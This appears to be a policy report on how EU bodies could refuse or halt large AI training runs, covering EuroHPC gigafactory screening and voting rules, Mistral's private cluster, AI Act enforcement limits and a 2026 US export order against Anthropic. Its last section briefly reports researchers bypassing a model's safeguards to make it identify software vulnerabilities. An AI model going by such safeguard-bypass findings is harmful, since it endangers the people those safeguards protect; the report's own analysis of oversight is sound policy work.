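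The developer's request has to go through the gigafactory's screening, even if the cloud company argues that this is a matter between it and its customer. The duty to screen users applies to the whole facility "without exception", and the tender expressly includes capacity that a cloud company manages or resells. Under the tender, anchor customers can keep operational autonomy over their capacity and the services they sell. They are also exempt from some of the site's sovereignty conditions, such as the rules on keeping data in the EU, but EuroHPC JU did not exempt them from the screening of users.

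The gigafactory would first check which country the developer comes from. In June EuroHPC JU planned to admit only users from "like-minded countries", meaning those whose companies may take part in the tender. The tender lists 64 countries and territories, including the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates but not China. Under that rule the American developer would pass this check, and a Chinese developer would be turned away without the public governance body having to meet.

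The agreement must also be one that might raise concerns about the Union's interests or security. "Might" sets a low bar, and a foreign company's request for half of a strategic facility would very likely meet it. However, the regulation does not assign anyone to decide which agreements go to the body. Under the tender, each bidder designs its own screening, which the evaluators consider when scoring the bid. The consortium will therefore probably decide what to refer, and it has a financial reason not to upset a cloud company that has reserved 60% of its processors.

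The body regularly monitors what types of users are on the site and how the consortium screens them, but it may only suggest additional measures. The monitoring would probably reveal habitually careless screening, though perhaps not before the run in question had finished.

If the consortium does refer the request, the body can refuse it to protect the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. AI safety is not on that list, but a model that could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen is clearly a security concern. The body would have a stronger legal basis for refusing compute for such a model than the Governing Board would have at JUPITER, where a court might doubt that restraining AI is among the Joint Undertaking's objectives. The body would find it harder to justify a refusal if the model's main danger was that its developer might lose control of it, although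 "security" is broad enough to include that.

Getting evidence would be a bigger problem. The screening rules mostly cover who the user is, and the tender does not require users to disclose what they intend to train, how large the run will be or what their safety tests have found. The body would have to ask for this information, and the developer would have a reason to answer only because it needed approval.

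Since the body can refuse a request, it can presumably also approve one on conditions. It could require the developer to pause the run if the model fails a safety test, and require the consortium to cancel the job if the developer doesn't pause it. The regulation neither provides for such conditions nor rules them out. A consortium that wanted the business would probably accept them. They would give the public side its best chance of influencing the run after it had started.

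After a refusal, the cloud company could still rent its 24,000 processors to another customer. It could also offer the American developer capacity in one of its own data centres, where the body has no authority.

The consortium could challenge the refusal at the General Court, which EuroHPC JU expects to hear disputes under the framework contract. It would argue that the agreement raised no real concern, or that the public governance body had interfered with its operational autonomy. The developer would find it harder to sue, because it has no contract with the public side. It would have to persuade the court that the refusal was an act of an EU body, even though the governance body is part of the gigafactory and includes national representatives.

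Delay would favour the public side in either case, because the developer could not start the run without approval unless a judge granted an interim order, and an average court case lasts about six times as long as the run. At DAEDALUS, by contrast, a disputed run could finish before a slow court ruled.

### A European developer, and a run already under way

Suppose a French company, owned and controlled in France, asks for the same 20,000 processors to train the same model. The consortium must screen it, as it must every user. But the body's approval is required only for entities from outside the EU, so the body could not refuse the French company, however dangerous the model. It would see the company in its regular monitoring and could suggest that the consortium look more closely. The consortium could itself turn the company away, but would not have to.

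The body's greatest weakness as a safety measure is that its approval right depends on a developer's nationality rather than on how dangerous the model is, because the Council designed the right to limit Europe's dependence on foreign companies.

The American developer could try to use this gap by signing through a subsidiary in Ireland. The article refers to "entities from third countries" without saying whether that includes an Irish company with an American parent. The developer could argue that the Council of the European Union left control out of this article on purpose, because the regulation mentions it explicitly elsewhere, for instance in the definition of the coordinator. The body would answer that, on that reading, any foreign company could avoid approval by registering a subsidiary. The body's argument seems stronger, because the clause is meant to protect the Union from foreign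 influence. But the framework contract should settle the point before it is disputed in court.

The approval right is also weak once a run has started, because it applies to "proposed" access agreements. Suppose the body approved the American developer's run, and tests on day 40 showed that the unfinished model was unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems. The regulation does not give the body a right to withdraw its approval.

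The contract must give the EU powers of scrutiny and control, and could fill this gap by including a right to suspend a user. EuroHPC JU bases the approval of foreign users on Article I.18 of the framework contract, but its tender specifications do not set out what that article provides. If Article I.18 allows the body to withdraw an approval, the consortium would have to act on the withdrawal. Otherwise, unless the body set conditions at the start, the consortium could cite its operational autonomy and let the run continue.

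If the developer needed more time, the body would have another chance to refuse, because an extension is arguably a new access agreement that would also need approval. Approving each large run separately would therefore give the body more control than approving the cloud company's reservation once for five years and leaving its customers to ordinary screening.

If the consortium admitted the developer without asking for a required approval, it would be in breach from the first day. Only the consortium's staff could cancel the job, but the Joint Undertaking could demand that the consortium end the run and, if necessary, use its contractual remedies, including termination if the breach was serious enough.

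### What happens when the body cannot agree

The Council left the body's working arrangements to the contract, and EuroHPC JU gave no voting rule for it in June. The rule matters most when several countries fund a site. In the tender specifications, EuroHPC JU gives the example of two countries that contribute €120 million and €80 million to match the EU's €200 million. The body would have three members, and the contract could let them vote in several ways:

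- If approval has to be unanimous, any of the three can keep the American developer out.
- If each member has one vote and the majority decides, the two countries can admit the developer over the Commission's objection.
- If votes depend on money and approval takes 75%, either the Commission or the country that paid €120 million can keep the developer out, but the other country cannot.

If only one country provided funding, both members would have to agree under any of these rules, unless the contract gave one of them a casting vote.

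A tied vote or a missing answer would normally block access, because the consortium needs explicit approval. The regulation sets no deadline after which silence counts as consent, and a contract that added one would be hard to reconcile with the word "explicit". The consortium could complain that the body was taking unreasonably long, but a court would be more likely to order the body to decide than to grant the approval itself.

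The Commission may be able to keep a foreign developer out of a gigafactory simply by not agreeing, whereas at JUPITER it needs 19 countries to vote with it before it can change who may use the Union's share. However, deadlock cannot block an agreement that the consortium never referred to the body. It also lets a run that the body has already approved continue, because nobody can assemble the votes to intervene.

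### Who controls the Governing Board's decisions about the body

The Joint Undertaking's Governing Board also votes on matters concerning the public governance body. The Council of the European Union chose the same kind of rule for these votes as for decommissioning JUPITER. A decision needs at least 75% of all votes, and the countries divide their half of the votes according to what each has committed to that gigafactory.

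In the tender's example, the country that pays €120 million provides 60% of the national money, so it gets 60% of the national half of the votes, or 30% of the total. The other country gets 20%, and the EU has 50%. The EU needs the larger payer's support to pass a decision, because their combined 80% is enough, while the 70% it would have with the smaller payer is not. Neither country can get a decision through without the EU.

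A country can block a decision alone only if it provides more than half of the national money. The table shows how the EU's choice of allies changes with the contributions.

| National contributions to one gigafactory | Each country's votes | Whose support the EU needs |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million from one country | 50% | That country's |
| €120 million and €80 million | 30% and 20% | The larger payer's |
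| €100 million each from two countries | 25% each | Either country's |
| €50 million each from four countries | 12.5% each | Any two countries' |
| €120 million, €80 million and €100 million | 20%, 13.3% and 16.7% | Any two countries' |

In the last row, a third country with no site of its own buys €100 million of computing time, which the tender allows. If such purchases count as contributions to the gigafactory, as seems likely, the country that paid €120 million would lose its veto.

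The regulation assigns the Board "decisions related to" the body but gives no further detail. The most natural reading is that the Board decides how the body is set up and what instructions it works under, while the body rules on individual requests, since Article 12b(18) assigns those to it. According to one slide in EuroHPC JU's June presentation, however, the Joint Undertaking approves high-risk foreign access. If that became the practice, the 75% rule might also apply to the American developer's request.

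On the more natural reading, the Commission would need the larger payer's support in a Board vote to strengthen the body, for example by letting it withdraw approvals. The consortium would also have to agree, because the body's arrangements are part of the contract. The larger payer will usually be a country with a big site on its territory, and it may not want to give that site's customers a reason to go elsewhere.

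### Setting conditions for the EU's own time

The Board uses a different majority to set the conditions for the computing time that the EU buys. A decision needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55% of the EU countries in the Joint Undertaking, representing at least 65% of those countries' combined population. If all 27 EU countries take part, at least 15 must agree. Members outside the EU cannot vote on these conditions, but they can vote on access to JUPITER.

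The population rule helps large countries. Germany, France and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, so they could together block a safety condition that all the others wanted. Ministers in the Council vote under a similar rule, but blocking a decision there takes at least four countries, and the gigafactory rule has no such minimum.

These conditions could apply to the French company that the public governance body cannot refuse, if the company used the EU's time. For instance, the Board could require a safety assessment from any developer before a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. But the conditions would cover at most about a sixth of a large site at its minimum size. EuroHPC JU lets each country allocate its own part, and the Board cannot set access conditions for private customers.

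The American developer would probably not qualify for the EU's computing time. The Board must reserve that time for users who live, are established or are located in an EU country or a country associated with certain EU funding programmes. Access is free for public bodies, the innovation work of small and growing companies, and some industrial research. EU-funded research projects get reserved capacity and priority in scheduling.

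A safety condition would be most useful for European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". The Joint Undertaking selects these projects through an EU-wide competition, and the Council of the European Union allows it to give them free time on AI Factories and gigafactories. The projects must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. If they publish the weights, as Tilde did, nobody can take the model back, so the Board would have to put any safety test into the competition rules or the conditions for the computing time.

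The Board's conditions would cover more of a site if EU countries lent the Joint Undertaking some of their own gigafactory time, as they can with AI Factories.

### The dispute over foreign cloud companies

The public governance body will have more requests to judge if foreign cloud companies become anchor customers. AI companies and the Joint Undertaking disagreed over how large a role the cloud companies should play.

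German AI businesses backed restrictions through their association, KI Bundesverband, which belongs to a European alliance representing more than 3,000 AI companies. The alliance made its case in March 2026 in the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter to the Governing Board and the Commission. It wanted to exclude consortia in which a non-European hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centres, held a dominant or controlling position, but it did not ask for a complete ban. It argued that without this exclusion, Europe would spend billions strengthening the dependence it wanted to escape.

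The alliance's demand on access went further. It wanted European users to have priority, and it wanted the public side to approve every allocation to a non-EU entity in advance, and only if the allocation demonstrably served European interests. Under the regulation, a foreign customer needs approval only if its agreement might raise concerns. Under the alliance's proposal, the American developer's request would have gone to the public side automatically, and the developer would have had to show that Europe would benefit. The proposal would not have changed how the French company's request is treated.

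The case for admitting foreign cloud companies is mainly financial, because a consortium has to pay for its site years before most European customers are ready to use it. EuroHPC JU expects cloud companies to help gigafactories open early and stay commercially viable, particularly in phase 1. Open Future explain that bidders have to show they can attract customers, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts, and that these customers don't have to be European. According to a Commission assessment they cite, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are expected to account for about 65% of Europe's demand for data centres by 2028. Data centre operators like to lease to these three because the contracts pay back the investment sooner.

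A consortium could instead look for many smaller customers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) describes one scenario built on anchor customers with high demand for AI computing and another built on many clients with low to moderate demand. Under the tender, a gigafactory may begin with a few large customers, but bidders must have a plan with a timetable for bringing in more users from the European AI industry.

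The alliance got part of what it wanted, because a foreign cloud company cannot control the coordinator and so cannot formally lead a consortium. But it can join one, and it can buy much of the capacity as an anchor customer with operational autonomy. Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the customers best able to pay for Europe's independence are the American companies whose dominance the policy is supposed to reduce.

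National governments pressed for limits on foreign participation before the regulation was adopted. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), they strengthened the safeguards on companies from countries outside the Joint Undertaking that want to join a consortium.

All the governments voted to adopt the regulation on 16 January 2026, but ten, including France, Germany, Poland and Spain, added a statement of concerns, which the Council of the European Union published with the result. The statement does not mention foreign cloud companies, so it supports neither side of the dispute. The ten governments objected that they had to make binding financial commitments within weeks, without having seen drafts of the call, the joint procurement agreement or the hosting agreement. They also wanted time to make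 sure that the sites would meet their security requirements. The hosting agreement was supposed to set out how the public governance body would work, so these governments voted to create the body without knowing how it would take decisions.

The dispute is about whom Europe depends on, and restricting foreign cloud companies would not necessarily make dangerous training easier to stop. A consortium that relies on one American cloud company for most of its income will find it hard to turn away that company's customers, and American law may also reach the company. But the American customers are the ones the body can refuse. If European developers replaced them, the site would do more for Europe's independence, but the body would have hardly any users left to approve.

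## A privately owned cluster in the EU, with Mistral's French data centre as the example

At a gigafactory, the Commission and the funding countries can reject some foreign users and new owners. They have no such rights at a data centre that a company built without a EuroHPC contract. Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, already trains them at a private site near Paris, and its cluster there is more powerful than JUPITER.

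### Processors, power and owners

The site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. According to Linklaters, the law firm that advised Mistral's lenders, the loan covers 13,800 NVIDIA GB300 processors. The GB300 is a generation newer than JUPITER's chips and performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100. The 13,800 processors are therefore equivalent to roughly 34,500 H100s, compared with about 24,000 for JUPITER.

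Other published figures differ. Around June 2026, NVIDIA said that 18,000 GB200 processors, a slightly older type, were already running and that the 44-megawatt site at Bruyères was still being built. A few weeks earlier, W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) had called Bruyères an existing 40-megawatt training site.

The two processor counts probably overlap. A rack of 72 of these processors draws about 130 kilowatts, so the combined 31,800 processors would need about 57 megawatts before cooling, but Linklaters put all of Mistral's capacity at 44 megawatts. A total of 18,000 processors would fit within that capacity and give Mistral up to 45,000 H100-equivalents. The calculations below use the lower figure of 34,500 H100-equivalents.

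Mealha (2026) reported in September, in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*, that Mistral had one facility running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden. Mistral also planned to have a 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis, near Bruyères, fully operating by the end of that month. Les Ulis is for running finished models, so Bruyères is the site that matters for training.

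Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel* lists Eclairion as the building's owner and Mistral as a tenant with a multi-year agreement, supported by the cloud company Fluidstack. Mistral pays for the processors and their installation, operation and maintenance with a loan of $830 million, or about $60,000 for each GB300. The loan has limited recourse, meaning that the lenders rely mainly on the cluster and its income for repayment and have only limited claims on the rest of the company.

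Mistral uses the cluster to train its own models and rents part of it to others. The first outside customers arrived in March 2026, according to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft Strikes 'Multi-billion Dollar' Deal for Mistral's AI Computing Power* (2026) reported that Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar deal in July to use Mistral's processors in Europe. The companies did not disclose how many processors the deal covers.

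### Public money without public control

The Joint Undertaking has no visible stake in the site. It owns neither the building nor the processors, it is not one of the seven lenders that Linklaters names, and the cluster is not among its 14 supercomputers. It therefore has no computing time there to refuse, reclaim or give to someone else, and no contract under which it could request a shutdown.

Other public bodies have put money into Mistral:

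- Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, is one of the seven lenders.
- Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution, is one of five large customers that have committed to buy future computing time from Mistral. They commit for about five years with no early exit, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*.
- The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the EU backs and the investment firm EQT manages, invested in the €3 billion share sale that Mealha describes.

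None of these roles includes a right to stop a training run. The whole €3 billion bought about 14% of a company valued at €21 billion, so the fund's stake must be smaller. EQT also has a duty to serve its investors, not the Commission's safety policy. Lenders can usually take control of the equipment after a default, but until then they want the processors to keep earning money. Caisse des Dépôts has given up the ability to threaten to leave, which even an ordinary customer has.

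Mistral could still have become subject to EuroHPC's conditions by joining a gigafactory, but it does not appear to have done so. In May 2026 eight French companies announced a bid under the name AION. One of them, the electricity company EDF (2026), listed the members and 19 of the partners. Mistral is among neither the members nor the partners listed, though it could be a partner EDF did not name, or could have joined before bidding for the large lot closed on 3 December.

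Mistral's largest plan lies outside the EuroHPC programme. In May 2025 it formed a joint venture with Bpifrance, NVIDIA and the Emirati investment fund MGX, as École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) announced. NVIDIA gives the planned capacity as 1.4 gigawatts and calls the project a network of "AI factories", its own marketing term, which is unrelated to the public AI Factories.

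If the Commission wanted to halt a run at Bruyères, it would need Mistral, whose staff can cancel a job within minutes, or Eclairion, which controls the building, to agree. Eclairion would risk a large claim for damages if it cut off a tenant without a legal order. French authorities could issue such an order if they had a basis in French law, while the Commission would have to rely on the AI Act.

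### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates companies that put general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, on the market. It imposes stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. A model is presumed to have systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office.

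| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | To check whether the developer is complying | Hand over documents, such as records of training and testing |
| Evaluate the model | If the information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model, if necessary including source code |
| Request measures against a risk | If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Reduce the risk |
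| Restrict, withdraw or recall | If this is necessary and appropriate | Limit distribution, or take the model off the market |

An official panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. The AI Office has to consult a board of member state representatives before it evaluates a model, but it does not need the board's consent. The Commission can therefore act here without the 19 allies it would need to change the access conditions at JUPITER.

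The measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mealha reports that Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass a billion by the end of 2026. If its turnover were €1 billion, the maximum fine would be €30 million, about 1% of what it raised in September. The maximum fine would be a more serious threat to a company with large sales and little spare cash.

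Developers of general-purpose models, including Mistral, have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026, did not change these dates. According to Mealha, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

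### Whether the Act reaches a run before release

If Mistral started a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 March 2027, using all 13,800 processors at Bruyères at 40% of their rated speed, the run would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on 9 March and finish on 24 May. Mistral would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold. It would know this by the day the run started, so the Commission should hear of the run by 15 March, more than two months before it finished.

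For a smaller run, the notice could come after the run had finished. A run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP would take Mistral just over eight days, so if the two weeks for giving notice began on the first day, it would end almost six days before the deadline.

By mid-April, tests might show that the unfinished model was unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems. The Commission could ask Mistral for the test results. It could reasonably argue that Mistral must answer, because a duty to notify during training would make little sense if the Commission could do nothing with the notice. The Act also requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. Mistral has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for some testing during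 development.

Mistral would have a strong reply, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still being used for research, development or prototyping. On this reading, the system at Bruyères would not yet legally be a general-purpose model, and Mistral would not yet be its provider. No court has decided between the two readings.

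Even if the Commission won the argument over information, it would struggle to justify an order to stop training. Its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern the model's availability on the market, and an unfinished model is not yet on the market. The Commission could describe a pause in training as a measure against systemic risk, but it would first have to complete an evaluation. A court might also ask why the EU's legislators listed removing a model from the market but not stopping its training.

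The Commission's position would be stronger if Mistral had already released a version of the model and were training it further. The Act would clearly apply to the released version, and an evaluation of it could reveal a danger that more training was likely to increase. A request to pause training would then be a plausible way to reduce the risk from a model already on the market. If Mistral were training a separate successor, the original objections would still apply.

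In the March example, Mistral most likely finishes the run and the Commission restricts the model's release. That would prevent ordinary customers in the EU from using the model, but the finished files would still be in the data centre, where someone could steal them. Mistral could also use the model for purely internal work, which the Act mostly does not cover if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. If Mistral had published the weights before the Commission acted, a recall could not retrieve downloaded copies.

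The Act also gives the Commission no power over the cluster itself. Eclairion and Fluidstack are not providers of Mistral's models, and Mistral is not the provider of a model that a customer trains on rented processors. The Act does not require any of the three companies to report a customer's large training run. Separate EU rules require large data centres to report their energy use every year, which reveals where big clusters are but not what anyone is training on them.

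The Commission's 2026 proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act is unlikely to give the EU authority to stop a training run in a privately owned data centre. When the Commission announced the plan in April 2025, it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, speed up permits, and help public bodies buy secure European cloud services. None of these aims requires that authority. If the law works as intended, it will increase the amount of private computing power that the EU cannot withhold. Parliament and the Council must also agree on a text before the law can take effect.

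### Training times from JUPITER to Texas

The time a training run takes is

*t* = *C* ÷ (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴)

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of H100-equivalents and *t* the time in seconds. The last figure is the speed assumed earlier, 40% of an H100's rating. Developers who train with less precise arithmetic can go up to about twice as fast, while breakdowns and poor connections between processors slow a run down.

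The table applies the formula to three sizes of training run. The smallest is the AI Act's threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI also found that the largest training runs had been growing four to five times a year. If that continued, a frontier model in late 2026 would take at least 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an extrapolation, since the leading developers no longer publish such figures.

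| Site | H100-equivalents | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 days | 20 months | 10 years |
| Mistral at Bruyères | 34,500 | 8 days | 14 months | 7 years |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 minimum | 100,000 | 3 days | 5 months | 2.4 years |
| AION's planned gigafactory | 288,000 | 1 day | 7 weeks | 10 months |
| OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, as planned in 2025 | 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2 weeks | 3 months |

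The AION figure comes from The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn for one of the EU's five planned AI gigafactory sites*, which describes a 200-megawatt facility equivalent to more than 288,000 H100s. The Abilene figure assumes about 400,000 GB200 processors, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s.

Training a current frontier model on either JUPITER or Mistral's site would take so long that the model would be years out of date when it was finished, so the Joint Undertaking cannot stop a frontier training run by withholding JUPITER.

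The gap may narrow for any fixed level of capability. At the low end of the estimates Barnett reports, the computing power required falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ in two years, and JUPITER could train it in 13 months. Control over the public machines might therefore matter for models that match today's best, although many private sites could also train them by then.

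Together, the seven gigafactories must have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in their first phase and 600,000 in their second. This capacity will be spread across separate sites, and most of it will belong to private customers. If the public side got the full 34% of the time at every site in the first phase, it would control about 75,000 H100-equivalents.

Mistral alone may soon have more than that. It wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, according to Linklaters. If the additional 156 megawatts provided as much computing per megawatt as AION expects, Mistral would have about 260,000 H100-equivalents, more than the minimum for all seven gigafactories in phase 1. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets a further target of up to one gigawatt by 2030, which would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the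 same ratio. Stanciuc notes that almost none of this exists yet. Mistral may also miss its dates, and it will use much of the capacity to run models rather than train them.

### Which developers could leave public machines

Mistral once used EuroHPC's computing time. When it released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, the Joint Undertaking's machine in Italy, as well as the American cloud company CoreWeave. Three years later its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told reporters that Mistral planned in the long term to rely entirely on capacity it built itself. Mistral might have been slowed in 2023 if the Joint Undertaking had refused it computing time, but a refusal would hardly affect the company now.

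Research groups and small companies depend much more on public machines, but only some of them need EuroHPC's. Tilde and the OpenEuroLLM project both trained on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer. According to NVIDIA, the French software company LINAGORA trained its Luciole models on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, and the start-up Pleias trains small models there. Jean Zay is a national machine, so the Joint Undertaking could not have refused either of them. Swiss universities trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on Switzerland's own national supercomputer.

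How easily a refused developer could move to a commercial cloud depends mostly on the size of its run. The costs below use the 2025 rental price of $2 to $3 an hour for an H100.

| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tilde's model, 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 116 | $0.5–0.75 million |
| Apertus, about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,000 | $9–13 million |
| AI Act threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | $14–21 million |
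| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 161,000 | $0.7–1 billion |
| Possible frontier run in late 2026, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 965,000 | $4–6 billion |

A company like Tilde could probably move within days if it had the money. Scaleway, a French cloud company, rents out NVIDIA's B300 processors on demand, and about 50 of them would replace the 116 H100s. A developer coming from JUPITER would have little work to do adapting its software, because JUPITER also has NVIDIA processors. Moving the saved files would also be quick, since even those of a trillion-parameter model would transfer in about three hours over the connection assumed for Tilde's files.

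To train a model at the AI Act's threshold, the developer would need thousands of processors in one place and would usually have to reserve them. Reserving them could take from a few weeks to several months, depending on how much capacity a cloud company has already sold. Mistral describes computing capacity in Europe as scarce and hard to secure. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the large customers that have reserved its future capacity evidently share the worry. A five-year commitment like theirs would make little sense for a developer with only one model to train.

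American clouds have far more processors, and the Joint Undertaking has no power to stop a European company from renting them. If the developer rented computing time from Microsoft, its work could in principle still run in France, on processors that Microsoft rents from Mistral.

The slowest alternative is to build a new cluster. Mistral started buying equipment in April 2025, received its first racks in July and had them in regular service by February 2026. Ten months is fast for such a project, and Mistral had wealthy investors and space in an existing data centre, both of which most start-ups lack.

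A public refusal would therefore most affect developers with the smallest runs and budgets, who are also the least likely to train a frontier model. A university group might have to give up its project because it lacked $10 million. A company planning a billion-dollar run would never have relied on JUPITER. A refusal would work best against the developers in between, who can afford part of a run around the AI Act's threshold but count on a public grant for the rest. Losing the grant could delay them by months while they looked for investors.

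Unlike control over computing power, the AI Act applies to a developer wherever its processors are. If Tilde had moved its training from Finland to a cloud in Texas, the Joint Undertaking would have lost all influence over it, but Tilde would still have had to meet the same rules to sell its model in the EU. The Commission can use the Act against Mistral and against American developers whose clusters it will never own, as long as they want European customers.

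## The American order against Anthropic in June 2026, a halt without ownership

In June 2026 the United States government made Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models from every customer in the world within hours. The government did not own the computers the models ran on. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement that followed as a de facto licensing system. Four months after the order, the Trump administration had not published the framework behind it.

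### Three days from release to order

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

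Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company immediately needed a licence to export either model or to give any "foreign person" access, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

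Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, impose a licence requirement on a single company. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS does not have to invite public comment first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that such a letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

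Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against the diversion of American technology to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited the risk of such diversion as his reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

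The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested, including a small one of its own, could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The order took effect before any independent body had decided who was right.

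### What stopped and what continued

The order and Anthropic's response to it affected some activities and left others alone:

| Activity | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use of Fable 5 | Stopped | Stopped | Restored |
| Use of Mythos 5 by outside organisations | Stopped | Allowed for approved partners | Allowed for approved partners, with wider access under discussion |
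| Use by Anthropic's foreign staff | Prohibited | Allowed for Mythos 5 | Allowed |
| Use by Anthropic's American staff | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training of new models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The order did not cover training because export controls apply to transfers, and American employees who train a model on servers in the United States transfer nothing to a foreigner. While the order was in force, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In the 18 days before the government lifted the order, a cluster of JUPITER's size could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to take a new model past the AI Act's threshold.

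The ban on foreign staff came closest to slowing research. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If the government applied the same ban to an unfinished model, the developer might lose experienced people during a training run, but it could continue the run with its American staff.

The order reached every data centre where customers used the models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their clouds, and a letter to Anthropic alone was enough to stop it there. This was possible because Anthropic, unlike Tilde, had never published its model's weights.

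### A negotiated end and a doubtful legal basis

On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

Anthropic had made several concessions. Its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to set aside computing power for the government's own tests.

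The order also influenced other developers. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to launch it broadly. The Center for American Progress argues that a framework is voluntary only in name once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework.

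The government might well have lost in court. A customer who uses Fable 5 receives its answers, not a copy of the model. Mayer Brown notes that BIS, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

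The government's best argument is that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the rules already treat a similar case differently. An American company may give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without making an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

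An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts did not slow the order, because Anthropic would have risked penalties by waiting for a judge.

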